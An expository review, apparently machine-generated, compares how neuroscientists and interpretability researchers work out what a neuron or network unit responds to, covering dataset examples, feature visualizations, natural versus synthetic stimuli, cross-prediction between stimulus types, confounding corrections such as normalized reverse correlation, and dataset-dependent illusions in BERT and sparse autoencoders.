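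A researcher needs some idea of what a unit does before drawing suitable test images. Cammarata and colleagues varied orientation and curvature because these seemed to matter most in the dataset examples. Rust and Movshon similarly describe two phases, broad exploration and then hypothesis testing. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* follows a similar order in studying 15 units that nobody had expected to find. Feature visualizations showed fine patterns on one side and coarse ones on the other. Dataset examples often showed a sharp object against a blurred background, but some showed the text of a watermark, so the units did not simply detect object boundaries. Finally, the researchers made images with a different frequency on each side, varying the orientation and the ratio between the frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations.

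Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, studied single network units the way physiologists study neurons. They found that many units were selective for the curvature of a shape's boundary wherever the shape appeared in the image.

### How far the two choices correspond

| In interpretability | Closest match in neuroscience | Main difference |
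|---|---|---|
| Dataset examples | Natural stimuli | Researchers choose examples for the response and usually see only the top of the ranking |
| Feature visualizations | Optimized stimuli for neurons | The network's gradient is exact |
| Hand-built probes, such as drawn curves | Gratings and other parametric stimuli | Researchers can test far more combinations |

A physiologist who fits a model to a neuron's responses to a film uses the whole film, including the scenes in which the neuron doesn't fire. An interpretability researcher who looks at Sharma's top 50 patches for a feature ignores the other 99.9% of patches. Cammarata and colleagues labelled a wider spread of images, which is closer to what the physiologist does.

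Feature visualizations and gratings are both artificial, but an experimenter knows what a grating contains before showing it, whereas a feature visualization can surprise the researcher who computed it and needs interpreting. Feature visualizations are more like the optimized images that neuroscientists compute for neurons, and Borowski and colleagues note that both are called "maximally exciting images". These images can also look alike. The images that best activate curve detectors contain small lines at right angles to the curve. Cammarata and colleagues point to a macaque V4 neuron for which a similar search found a circular shape with lines sticking out of it, though they regard this as weak evidence of a shared property.

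In *NEvo*, Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026) compared the responses predicted for all three kinds of stimulus in the same regions of the human brain. They used natural videos retrieved from a large collection, videos designed by hand to activate particular regions, and videos optimized by their own program. The predictions came from a model fitted to brain scans. The program writes a description of a video by choosing options such as subject, lighting and camera movement, then passes it to a video generator. It keeps the best 30% of 20 descriptions, recombines and randomly changes them, and repeats the process. The predicted responses to the optimized videos were as strong as those to the other two kinds, or stronger. An existing method that follows the gradient failed to produce meaningful videos for the two regions tested. The ranking still needs to be tested in real brains.

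Tang and colleagues needed a model because nobody can calculate the gradient of a living brain region. Researchers with full access to a network can calculate its exact gradient, get the same activation every time for the same input, read and change every weight, and run as many trials as computing time allows. Cammarata and colleagues mention analysing billions of activations across a dataset. The shortage of recording time that limits how many stimuli physiologists can use therefore matters much less in a network. It is still hard to find out which part of a photograph caused a response, although exact gradients and repeated edits make it easier.

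Researchers also know what a network was trained on, so they can define "natural" more precisely for networks than for animals. Evolution and experience shaped animals' visual systems, and a collection of photographs can only approximate the inputs involved. A trained network's natural stimuli are its training data, such as ImageNet photographs, pictures of aircraft or text from the web. This strengthens the argument for testing a system on the inputs that shaped it, because researchers can sample exactly those inputs. However, accidental features of the training set, such as a large number of clocks, will also appear in the examples.

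### The best film clip and the best artificial stimulus for one fly cell

A model of the fruit fly's visual system belongs to both neuroscience and interpretability. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network whose units and connections correspond to real neurons and the connections between them. They took the wiring from a connectome, a map of neural connections traced with electron microscopes. The model has 45,669 units of 64 cell types, but the connectome fixes so much of it that only 734 parameters had to be learned.

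The researchers trained 50 versions of the network to estimate motion in *Sintel*, a computer-animated film, without using recordings of neural activity. They compared the networks' predictions with results from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction across the versions correctly identified whether a cell type responds more to light or to darkness for all 32 types whose preference was known.

The cell type T4c responds to bright edges that move upwards. The researchers looked for its best stimulus using the version of the model that performed best on the motion task. They ran the film clips, including flipped and rotated copies, through the model and selected the clip X* that produced the highest response in a T4c unit. This step is the same as finding a dataset example for a unit.

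A whole clip contains much that the cell ignores, so they then adjusted it to make this sum small:

Σ (V(X*) − V(X′))² + (1/C) Σ (X′ − 0.5)²

V is the unit's response at each moment, X′ is the adjusted clip, and C is the number of points in the image, here 721. The first term keeps the response the same as for the original clip. The second pulls every point towards 0.5, a medium grey, so points that don't affect the unit turn grey and the parts that drive it remain. This partly answers the objection that examples mix what causes a response with what merely appears alongside it.

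The remaining stimulus was a dark disc in the centre, followed by a bright edge moving upwards. For T5c, which responds to dark edges, it was a bright disc followed by a dark edge moving upwards. Lappalainen and colleagues point out that both stimuli mix bright and dark, whereas one might have expected purely bright stimuli for T4 cells and purely dark ones for T5 cells. The mixture suggests that the light and dark pathways interact.

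The researchers also computed artificial stimuli that maximize the same units' responses, and compared them with the film clips and the cells' preferred moving edges. In principle, the best artificial stimulus must drive a unit at least as strongly as the best clip, because the search space includes every clip. A higher response would therefore show little more than that the search succeeded, so it is more useful to compare what the stimuli contain.

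In the standard test, the researchers moved a bright or dark edge across a grey background in 12 directions and at six speeds. This test correctly identified T4c's preferred direction and its preference for light, but no dark disc came before the bright edge, so the test could not have revealed the disc's effect. *Data driven deep neural network models of visual processing in Drosophila* (2024) reports a similar limit for other cells in the fly's visual system. Networks with very different designs predicted responses about equally well, and the researchers concluded that moving spots and bars are too simple to tell the networks apart.

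*Sintel* is an animated film, so the clip is natural only in the sense that the model was trained on the film. The best clip also depends on the version of the model. The 50 versions fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, downward motion or no direction at all. Their average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The version with the smallest error happened to belong to the upward group, which matches real flies, but the margin was narrow. A search in the downward group would probably have returned a clip with an edge moving downwards. An experimenter could test the prediction about the disc by recording from a real T4c cell while showing the bright edge with and without the dark disc before it.

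## Whether a model built from one kind of stimulus predicts responses to another

A model that describes a neuron well for one kind of stimulus may fail for another, and researchers can measure the failure by cross-prediction. They record the neuron's responses to two kinds of stimulus, such as noise and films, and fit a separate model to each set of responses. They then test both models on new stimuli of both kinds. If the noise model predicts responses to films as well as the film model does, its description of the neuron holds for both kinds of stimulus.

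If Olshausen and Field are right, models fitted to gratings or noise should predict responses to natural scenes poorly. But Rust and Movshon expect the same of any model that leaves out known mechanisms, so this failure wouldn't show which view is correct. Researchers can learn more by also testing models fitted to natural scenes on gratings or noise, and by finding out why a model fails.

### Models of visual cortex

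An early result favoured natural stimuli. David, Vinje and Gallant, in *Natural stimulus statistics alter the receptive field structure of V1 neurons* (2004), recorded the responses of V1 neurons in awake macaques to a rapid sequence of gratings and to a film that imitated what each neuron's receptive field would encounter as the animal looked around a natural scene. They fitted the same type of model to each set of responses and used both models to predict responses to new natural film. On average, the film model's predictions were more than twice as accurate as the grating model's, and they were more accurate for over three quarters of the neurons.

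The two fits differed mainly in their inhibition. The film models often had stronger inhibition late in the response, and the patterns that suppressed a neuron changed more than the patterns that excited it. These changes accounted for the whole difference in accuracy. However, the comparison favored the film models, because the test stimuli were of the same kind as their training data.

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of stimulus. In *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, David and Gallant (2005) fitted two models to the responses of 72 macaque V1 neurons to the same natural-vision films. One model took pixel values as its input, and the other took the power at each orientation and spatial frequency, which discards phase and so suits complex cells. After correction for noise and limited data, the pixel model explained 21% of the explainable variance and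 the power model explained 40%.

Those corrections were large. Without them, the two models explained 13% and 19% of the variance. For one neuron with 11,000 samples of stimulus and response, David and Gallant estimated that unlimited data would have raised the power model's score from 18% to 25%. A model can therefore do badly on a new kind of stimulus just because it was fitted to too little data.

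In *Natural versus synthetic stimuli for estimating receptive field models* (2012), Vargha Talebi and Curtis Baker recorded from simple cells in area 18 of the cat, a visual area next to V1, using white noise, short bars and natural images. For each type of stimulus, they estimated a filter and then a nonlinear curve, and used the resulting model to predict responses to all three types and to gratings. The models fitted to natural images generalized best to the other types and also predicted the cells' tuning to gratings well. White noise often produced weak responses, which led to noisy filters.

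### Did the fitting method favour natural images?

A neuroscience blog post, xcorr's *Natural vs. synthetic stimuli for estimating receptive fields*, argues that Talebi and Baker's comparison was uneven. They fitted each filter with early stopping, which starts with all weights at zero, adjusts them in small steps to reduce the prediction error, and stops when predictions on held-out data no longer improve. Neighbouring pixels in natural images are correlated, which affects the order in which the procedure finds the weights.

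Take a cell that responds only to the left of two neighbouring pixels, so that its true weights are (1, 0). Let each pixel have a variance of 1. If w is the current estimate, one step with a step size of 0.5 gives

w_new = w + 0.5 C((1, 0) − w)

where C is the table of variances and correlations. In white noise the pixels are uncorrelated, and C leaves the weights it multiplies unchanged. If the correlation is 0.9, C turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.9), which spreads the weight onto the right pixel.

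| Steps taken | Weights from white noise | Weights from correlated pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.00) | (0.50, 0.45) |
| 10 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.70, 0.30) |
| Unlimited | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) |

Stopping the fit early makes neighbouring weights similar when the stimulus is correlated. That distorts the estimate for the two-pixel cell, but it removes noise from estimates of real receptive fields because they usually vary smoothly. With white noise, stopping early only makes all the weights smaller. Early stopping therefore gave only the natural-image fits a helpful assumption of smoothness.

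xcorr has two further objections. Talebi and Baker fitted the nonlinear curve only after the filter, which can distort the filter when the stimulus distribution lacks the right symmetry. They also reused the curve on the other ensembles, although gain control probably changes a cell's threshold and sensitivity from one ensemble to the next. Even so, xcorr finds the results "pretty convincing nonetheless", and suspects that the effects of early stopping and of the late fit partly cancel out.

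The advantage over white noise is unsurprising, since white noise evokes weak responses, and weak responses give noisy filters under any fitting method. According to xcorr, the advantage over short bars was largest in estimating which spatial frequencies a cell prefers, probably because the two stimulus sets contain different amounts of each frequency. If so, the result supports using stimuli with a wide range of spatial frequencies, which need not be photographs.

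### Opposite results in the retina

Simple models can fail to transfer even in the retina, the first stage of visual processing. In *Testing pseudo-linear models of responses to natural scenes in primate retina* (2016), Heitman, Brackbill and colleagues studied macaque retinal ganglion cells with a model that extended the LN model by letting recent spikes affect the next one. It reproduced responses to white noise accurately but did not generalize to natural images with simulated eye movements. It also did poorly when they fitted and tested it on natural images alone, so the problem was the model's form rather than the training stimulus.

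Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, tested transfer in both directions in 172 ganglion cells from two marmoset retinas. They showed the isolated retinas white noise and then a natural film with simulated eye movements. Their LN model described each receptive field as a centre minus a surround, each with a bell-shaped spatial profile and its own time course. They fitted the model using the same number of frames from each stimulus.

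To test transfer, they froze the spatial filter of a model fitted to one stimulus and refitted the time courses and the final curve to the other stimulus. Refitting the curve avoids xcorr's objection to reusing it, and any loss of accuracy must then come from the spatial filter.

The cells fell into four groups. ON cells respond to brightening and OFF cells to darkening. Midget and parasol cells are well-known primate types, and the "large OFF" group contains several kinds of cell with wide receptive fields. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured responses when the spatial filter came from the same kind of stimulus as the test, and how much the correlation dropped when the filter came from the other kind.

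| Cells | Tested on noise | Drop with film filter | Tested on film | Drop with noise filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OFF parasol | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| ON parasol | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Large OFF | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Every filter predicted responses less well on the other stimulus than on the one it was built from. In three of the four groups, performance dropped far more when film filters were tested on noise than when noise filters were tested on film, the reverse of what Talebi and Baker found in cat cortex. In the fourth group, ON parasol cells, the two drops were equal.

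A film tests fine detail only weakly, so the small losses on film don't mean that the noise filters were nearly right. In the two-pixel example, suppose the cell's true weights are (1, 0) and a model has the blurred weights (0.5, 0.5). If the correlation between the pixels is 0.9, the model's prediction correlates with the cell's response at √0.95, or 0.97. In white noise, the prediction's correlation with the response falls to √0.5, or 0.71. Vystrčilová and colleagues make the same point about their own scores, noting that most of the film's power is at low spatial frequencies, while the filters differed more at high ones.

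Filters fitted to the film had larger centres in midget cells and stronger surrounds in all four cell groups. Both differences persisted in a more flexible model with 225 freely adjustable spatial weights, although in that model the large OFF cells, whose estimates were the noisiest, appeared to have smaller centres under the film. Efficient coding predicts stronger surrounds under natural stimulation, but the surrounds noticeably evened out the film's power spectrum only in ON parasol cells.

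Vystrčilová and colleagues conclude that the cells adapt to the stimulus. They consider whether the film constrained the fit less tightly and so gave poorer estimates of the filters. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the noise filters largely lacked a surround, which physiologists know these cells have. They think white noise did not engage the surround.

They also rule out some simpler causes. The cells responded equally reliably to both stimuli, with an average correlation of 0.77 between repeats. The film was 25% dimmer than the noise, but dim light usually weakens the surround, which was stronger under the film. They acknowledge that they had no third stimulus to measure the receptive field after both noise and film. The film also came after the noise, so slow changes in the isolated tissue may have contributed.

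### A changed neuron or an incomplete model

When a filter fitted to one kind of stimulus fails to predict responses to another, the neuron may have adapted, so that its receptive field differs between the two. Alternatively, the neuron may follow the same fixed rule for both stimuli, but the model may be too simple to capture that rule, so fitting it to each stimulus gives different weights.

Consider a cell with a response of

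r = x₁ + x₂³

where x₁ and x₂ are independent inputs drawn from bell curves with a mean of zero. A researcher fits the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. For independent inputs, the best weight is the average of the response times the input, divided by the average of the input squared. For x₁ this gives 1. For x₂ it gives

w₂ = (average of x₂⁴) / (average of x₂²) = 3σ₂⁴ / σ₂² = 3σ₂²

where σ₂² is the variance of x₂. If the variance is 1, the best weight is 3. If the researcher switches to a stimulus with a variance of 0.25, the best weight falls to 0.75. The cell seems to have lost three quarters of its sensitivity to x₂, although its rule is the same as before.

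The transfer scores show a failure too. Keep the variance of x₁ at 1, and call the stimulus broad when x₂ has a variance of 1 and narrow when it has a variance of 0.25. The correlations between the model's predictions and the cell's responses are then:

| Model fitted on | Tested on broad stimulus | Tested on narrow stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Broad stimulus | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Narrow stimulus | 0.65 | 0.96 |

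Each model predicts responses to the other's stimulus less well than the model built from that stimulus, by 0.14 and 0.18. These losses are about as large as those in the marmoset retina, and they occur even without adaptation, noise or a shortage of data.

A fixed rule, with no change in the circuit, could also explain the missing surround. Suppose the surround averages 100 pixels and inhibits the cell only when this average is large. In white noise the pixels vary independently, so their average varies only a tenth as much as a single pixel and may never be large enough. In a film, neighbouring pixels brighten together, so the average varies much more. A researcher would then find a surround with the film but not with noise, and Vystrčilová and colleagues could be right that noise does not engage it.

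The distinction depends partly on how much stimulus history the model includes. An adapting neuron's response depends on stimuli from some time ago, and a model with a long enough memory could describe that dependence with a single fixed rule. The LN models in these experiments cover only a fraction of a second. Experimenters can still separate slow changes from immediate ones by showing the same short test stimulus after a period of noise and after a period of film. If the responses differ, the neuron's state has changed, and a rule that depends only on the current image can't explain the difference.

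### How far better fitting removes the difference

Researchers can also try to fit the model in a way that does not depend on the stimulus. For natural films, David and Gallant estimated their filters as if the cell were linear, then chose a threshold. They noted that the threshold could distort the filters' shape because natural stimuli are not normally distributed. They added that nobody had determined how large the distortion was in practice.

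Tatyana Sharpee, Kenneth Miller and Michael Stryker addressed this in *On the importance of static nonlinearity in estimating spatiotemporal neural filters with natural stimuli* (2008). They compared two ways of estimating filters for simple cells in cat V1. One was the usual linear method, which corrects the spike-triggered average for correlations in the stimulus. The other allows for the nonlinear curve of an LN model from the start. It searches for the weights w that maximize

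I(w) = Σ P(s | spike) log₂ [P(s | spike) / P(s)]

Here s is the weighted sum w · x, P(s) is how often each value of s occurs in the whole stimulus, and P(s | spike) is how often that value occurs just before a spike. If s is unrelated to the cell's firing, the two distributions are the same and I is zero. If the cell fires exactly when s is positive, and s is positive half the time, then every positive value is twice as common before spikes as in the stimulus overall, and I is log₂ 2, or 1 bit per spike. The method does not require knowing the curve, and it works for any stimulus distribution.

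The two methods gave similar filters with noise, as expected from the mathematics of the spike-triggered average, but could give profoundly different filters with natural stimuli. The filters from the better method predicted responses more accurately and depended less on the stimulus, so part of the apparent difference between noise and natural filters had come from the fitting. But the spatial properties of the filters still differed significantly between the two kinds of stimulus. Smoothing the linear filters improved their predictions but distorted their sensitivity, especially to low spatial frequencies.

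An earlier experiment suggests that some of the remaining difference is adaptation. *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex* (Sharpee, Sugihara and colleagues, 2006) compared natural scenes with noise of the same average brightness and contrast, again in cat V1. The filters became more sensitive to spatial frequencies that were scarce in the current stimulus, over a period of 40 seconds to many minutes. The cell in the cubic example would show its new weights as soon as the stimulus changed. A gradual change is much harder to explain with a fixed rule, so it is stronger evidence for adaptation than a difference between two fitted filters.

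A better method cannot recover a part of the cell's rule that the stimulus rarely tests. A study of cat V1 in the abstracts of the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020) compared white noise and natural scenes of equal contrast, using a model that allows several filters per cell. Natural scenes revealed about twice as many filters, and the researchers ruled out higher firing rates as the cause. They found that particular patterns reach much higher contrast in natural scenes than in noise, even when overall contrast is the same.

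The researchers interpreted the extra filters as a sign of adaptation, but the cubic example suggests that adaptation may not be needed to explain them. When the variance of x₂ falls from 1 to 0.25, the variance that x₂³ contributes to the response falls 64-fold, from 15 to about 0.23. An analysis with limited data could easily miss x₂ under the weaker stimulus and find it under the stronger one.

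### Deep networks tested outside their training stimuli

If models fail to transfer because they leave out nonlinear mechanisms, models with more nonlinear stages should transfer better. McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested this on the salamander retina in *Deep learning models of the retinal response to natural scenes* (2016). They fitted multilayer networks to the retina's responses to white noise and to natural scenes. The networks predicted responses much more accurately than LN models and generalized better from one kind of stimulus to the other. The LN models therefore transferred poorly at least partly because they were too simple.

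The direction of transfer still matters for deep networks. In *Stimulus domain transfer in recurrent models for large scale cortical population prediction on video* (2018), Sinz, Ecker and colleagues fitted a network to the activity of thousands of neurons in mouse V1. A network trained on natural films correctly predicted the orientation tuning that the neurons showed in response to noise. When the researchers retrained only its last layer, it predicted responses to both films and noise well. A network trained on noise did not predict responses to films well, even after the researchers retrained its last layer. Early layers trained on films seem to contain the filters needed for noise, while those trained on noise seem to lack some of the filters needed for films. This agrees with Talebi and Baker's result, which came from a very different model and species.

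Wang, Fahey and colleagues took the approach further in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types and anatomy* (2025). They trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of many mice watching natural videos. After being fitted to a new mouse with a small amount of extra data, the network predicted responses to kinds of stimuli it hadn't been trained on, including noise patterns and dots moving together. This shows that one set of weights, learned from natural videos, can predict responses to quite different artificial stimuli. It doesn't rule out adaptation, because the network has some memory of recent frames.

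A model trained on natural images may predict responses poorly even for other natural images. In *Benchmarking out-of-distribution generalization capabilities of DNN-based encoding models for the ventral visual cortex*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) recorded from inferotemporal cortex in seven macaques that viewed 8,233 natural images. They trained models on images from one part of a range, such as a range of contrasts or hues, and tested them on images from another part. In the worst case, a model kept only 20% of the accuracy it had on images like those in its training set. Accuracy fell more when the test images were further from the training images, as measured by the features of an object-recognition network.

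The range of the training stimuli therefore seems to matter more than whether they are natural. Models trained on natural videos may predict responses to noise well because the videos contain many patterns at many contrasts, an advantage that a set of photographs with a narrow range of contrasts lacks.

### The same unit in different text datasets

Interpretability researchers face the corresponding problem when they explain a unit from the examples in one dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran sentences from several datasets through the model, including Wikipedia articles, books and Quora questions, and looked at the sentences that activated each unit most. A unit's top sentences within one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but the theme was often different in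 another dataset. The same happened with weighted sums of units.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion to two causes. Each dataset covers only a narrow part of the range of possible English sentences, and BERT's internal representations place sentences with similar content close together. The sentences in a dataset that most strongly activate a unit may therefore come from one small cluster and share a theme that has little to do with how the unit responds in general.

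A simple unit can produce this result. Suppose its activation is m + d, where m measures how much a sentence is about music and d how much it is about dates. In a collection of questions, m ranges from 0 to 5 and d only from 0 to 1, so the top sentences are all about music. In an encyclopedia the ranges are reversed, and the top sentences are full of dates. A researcher who has seen only the questions will call it a music unit and expect a sentence about the date of a battle to produce almost no activation. That sentence may produce an activation of 5.

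This unit is linear, so the researcher could have found both properties by fitting a model to its activations on all the questions. Looking only at the top of the ranking hides the smaller effect of d. A full fit would not be reliable for every unit, because the fitted weights for a more complicated unit could change from dataset to dataset, as they did in the cubic example.

The difference Bolukbasi and colleagues found between datasets comes entirely from the sample of sentences and the way researchers describe it, not from adaptation. BERT's weights are fixed after training, and it keeps nothing from one sentence to the next, so a unit applies the same function to every dataset. Neuroscientists can rarely rule out a change in the cell so easily.

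The features a sparse autoencoder finds may also depend on the dataset used to train it. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the activations of a small chat model. They then tested how well the autoencoders could reconstruct a direction in the activations that controls whether the model refuses a request. Autoencoders trained on chatbot conversations could reconstruct it from a few understandable features. Those trained on general text did much worse, presumably because that text contains few refusals.

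Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any explanation of a unit on several datasets, which only requires running more text through the model. Some explanations pass such a test. For example, units thought to detect curves also responded strongly to curves that Cammarata and colleagues drew themselves.

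## Whether natural examples can show which feature causes a response

An explanation of a unit can fit several datasets and still name the wrong feature, if the right and wrong features occur together in all of them. Nearly every photograph of a dog's eyes also shows its face, so a unit that responds to the eyes will have much the same top examples as one that responds to the face. Statisticians call this confounding. Physiologists have the same problem when they show neurons natural scenes, and in the simplest case they can calculate the size of the error and how much extra data they need to remove it.

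### Two features that occur together

Suppose a neuron responds only to feature A, so that r = A. Feature B has no effect on the neuron, but in natural scenes its correlation with A is 0.9. Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A researcher who doesn't know any of this measures how closely each feature goes with the response, by averaging the product of the two:

c_A = average of A × r = 1

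c_B = average of B × r = 0.9

The spike-triggered average has the same problem at every pixel. It gives B 0.9 of A's weight even though B has no effect on the response. A longer recording won't correct this, because with more data the estimate only gets closer to 0.9.

However, the researcher also has the stimuli, and can measure from them how strongly A and B are correlated. If the response is a weighted sum of the two features, each average mixes both weights:

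c_A = w_A + 0.9 w_B

c_B = 0.9 w_A + w_B

In matrix form this is c = Cw, where C is the table of correlations between the features. The solution is w = C⁻¹c, which here gives

w_A = (c_A − 0.9 c_B) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.19 / 0.19 = 1

w_B = (c_B − 0.9 c_A) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0 / 0.19 = 0

The correction removes B completely. But measured averages contain errors, because neurons are noisy, and dividing by 0.19 magnifies those errors. With N stimuli, noise of variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between the features, each estimated weight has a variance of

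(σ² / N) × 1 / (1 − ρ²)

The last factor is about 5.3 when ρ is 0.9, so the researcher needs about 5.3 times as many stimuli to reach the same precision as with uncorrelated features. The factor is 1.3 when ρ is 0.5 and 50 when ρ is 0.99.

Only stimuli in which A and B differ can tell them apart, and such stimuli are scarce in these scenes. The sum A + B has a variance of 3.8, and the difference A − B has a variance of 0.2. Compared with an experiment on uncorrelated features, this one estimates w_A + w_B more precisely, but the variance of its estimate of w_A − w_B is ten times as large. Deep networks fitted to recordings have the same weakness. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) points out, before fitting models to macaque V1 and V4, that natural images constrain such a model mainly in the directions in which the images vary, and only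 weakly in others.

### Normalized reverse correlation

In *Estimating spatio-temporal receptive fields of auditory and visual neurons*, Theunissen, David and colleagues (2001) worked out this correction, later called normalized reverse correlation, for natural sounds and films. For sounds, their features were the loudness in each of 31 frequency bands at each recent moment. In zebra finch song, all the bands tend to get louder and softer together, so almost every feature is confounded with many others.

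They compared two versions of the correction. The simpler one assumes that the correlation between two points depends only on the distance between them, so the correction reduces to dividing by the power spectrum, one frequency at a time. The full version uses the whole table C. A very large collection of photographs would satisfy the simpler version's assumption, but birdsong and a 50-second film shown through a round window do not.

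Both versions need a safeguard, because some combinations of features, such as A − B above, hardly vary in natural stimuli, and dividing by their tiny variance would fill the estimate with noise. Theunissen and colleagues therefore dropped every combination whose variance fell below a cut-off, choosing the cut-off that best predicted responses held out of the fit. Dropping A − B in the two-feature example leaves only the sum, so the estimated weights become 0.5 and 0.5. This removes the noise, but also the evidence that B doesn't matter. Similarly, in one of their simulations, a model neuron responded to a single frequency at a single instant, but the estimate was blurred when they probed it with songs, tones or speech, because those sounds lack the rapid changes needed to locate the response precisely.

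The full correction predicted responses to new songs better than the simpler one in each of seven neurons from the auditory forebrains of three songbirds. The researchers also fitted models to the responses of a complex cell in macaque V1 to natural film and a rapid sequence of gratings, then tested the models on new film.

| Stimulus used for fitting | Correction | Correlation with responses to new film |
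|---|---|---|
| Natural film | None | 0.48 |
| Natural film | Simpler version | 0.67 |
| Natural film | Full version | 0.84 |
| Gratings | None needed | 0.52 |

The first three rows come from the same recordings, so the rise from 0.48 to 0.84 is due to the correction alone. The comparison with gratings is less fair because the test stimulus was film, and the film model had 20 minutes of recording (40 seconds of film repeated 30 times) against about four minutes for the grating model. All four numbers come from a single cell. The film model preferred coarser stripes than the grating model did, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the neuron had behaved differently or the cut-off had removed the fine detail.

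### Thresholds and skewed brightness

The correction assumes that the response is a weighted sum of the features, and it can choose the wrong feature if this is false. Let A take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and let the neuron fire one spike when A is 1 and none otherwise. B might be the glare around a very bright light, which is 1 whenever A is 1 and 0 otherwise. The correlation between A and B is 0.87. Either feature could explain the spikes perfectly, but the correction gives B a weight of 1 and A a weight of 0 because the response is linear only in B. No amount of data from these scenes would change this, because they never contain the bright light without the glare.

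Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, measured the error by simulating a simple cell that had one filter and a threshold and viewed patches of photographs. To exclude noise as a cause, they calculated the spike-triggered average from the cell's exact firing rates, which is equivalent to recording forever. After they applied C⁻¹, the result's overlap with the true filter was 0.14, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

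The correction recovered the filter from responses to random images that had the same pairwise correlations as the photographs but followed bell curves. It also worked with photographs if the cell was so noisy that its threshold blurred into nearly a straight line. The correction therefore fails only when the response is nonlinear and the stimulus departs from the bell curve, as is the case in most experiments with natural scenes.

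The information-maximizing method that Sharpee later used on cat V1 reached an overlap of 0.92 from about 50,000 simulated spikes, but it still assumes that the response depends on only a few weighted sums of the pixels. Sharpee and colleagues also found that natural scenes are so strongly correlated that even a randomly chosen filter had a good chance of capturing 60% of the information in a spike. This is a reason for caution about the 0.84 in the table above.

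Natural scenes contain many dark points and a few very bright ones, and this skew can mislead the analysis even when the brightness values are uncorrelated. *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* (Lesica, Ishii and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a model neuron that weights two successive brightness values by 0.3 and −0.15 and does not respond when the sum is negative. The two values follow an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on the bright side. They are independent, so C⁻¹ has no correlations to remove. Yet the average stimulus, weighted by the response, is proportional to 0.3 and −0.055, so the inhibition appears at about a third of its true strength.

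Lesica and colleagues correct this by giving more weight to stimuli that are rare compared with others of the same overall strength, which makes the distribution symmetrical again. They tested the correction on ten ganglion cells from salamander retinas that viewed a natural sequence of brightness values. The corrected filter predicted responses to new stimuli 5% better than a filter corrected only for correlations, and 11% better than one estimated from white noise. The gains are modest, and the method becomes less reliable as the number of pixels grows, because the researcher has to estimate how often each kind of stimulus occurs. Several earlier simulations had found hardly any bias of this sort, so its size seems to depend on the stimuli. Lesica and colleagues recommend checking for it in each new experiment.

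### Hiding part of a photograph

Because noise is not a problem in an artificial network, a researcher could find the weights exactly from a handful of images if a unit's activation were a weighted sum of A and B, no matter how strongly A and B were correlated. But units deep in a network are far from linear, and nobody has a complete list of the features in a photograph to put into the table C. Looking at a unit's top examples does not remove the confounding.

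Olah and colleagues argued that feature visualization avoids this problem. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether it helps people identify what causes a unit to activate. They reasoned that someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how the activation changes when part of an image is hidden.

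For each of their InceptionV1 units, they took a photograph that activated it strongly and covered part of it with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. In one copy the square was at the position that reduced the activation most, and in the other at the position that left the activation highest. Participants saw both copies and chose the one that they thought activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. To help them, they had nine reference images of one of these kinds:

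- feature visualizations, made with the method of Olah and colleagues and varied as much as possible
- the dataset examples that activated the unit most
- five dataset examples and four feature visualizations
- dataset examples with everything blurred except the most important patch

A fifth group saw no reference images. Each group had 50 online participants, who answered 18 questions about units from nine layers.

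People with no references chose correctly 60% of the time. Feature visualizations raised this to 67%, and the other three kinds of reference gave between 66% and 67%. Only the group without references differed significantly from the rest. Feature visualizations therefore helped slightly, but no more than ordinary dataset examples. A simple rule that ignores the unit, choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden, scored 63%. So did choosing the copy in which the square hid the area with less contrast.

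The two first authors took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Difficulty varied much more between units than between kinds of reference image. People did well on a unit that seemed to respond to something yellow and black, and did badly where neither the references nor the photograph suggested what the unit responded to. They also did better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

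The experiment counts against the claim that optimized images give people special insight into causes, but it doesn't show that dataset examples reveal causes either. The photographs in the questions were top dataset examples, which may have favoured the natural references. The test is also imprecise because it uses a square of fixed size, which can cover a dog's eyes and much of its face at once. A person who wrongly thinks that the unit responds to faces will then still choose correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest more complex changes to the images for future tests.

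### The most active patch and its cause

Researchers who study sparse autoencoder features often look at which images activate a feature and where in those images it is active. This works well if the activation in a patch depends on what the patch shows. But each layer of a vision transformer passes information between all the patches, so a feature may be active in one patch because of something in another.

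Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, examined this in a version of CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions. One feature, which they labelled "despair", was most active in a patch of empty floor. Their method, CaFE, works backwards from that activation through the network to estimate how much each patch of the original image contributed. It traced the activation to spilled pills, and the feature fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the most active patch might have concluded that the feature detects floors.

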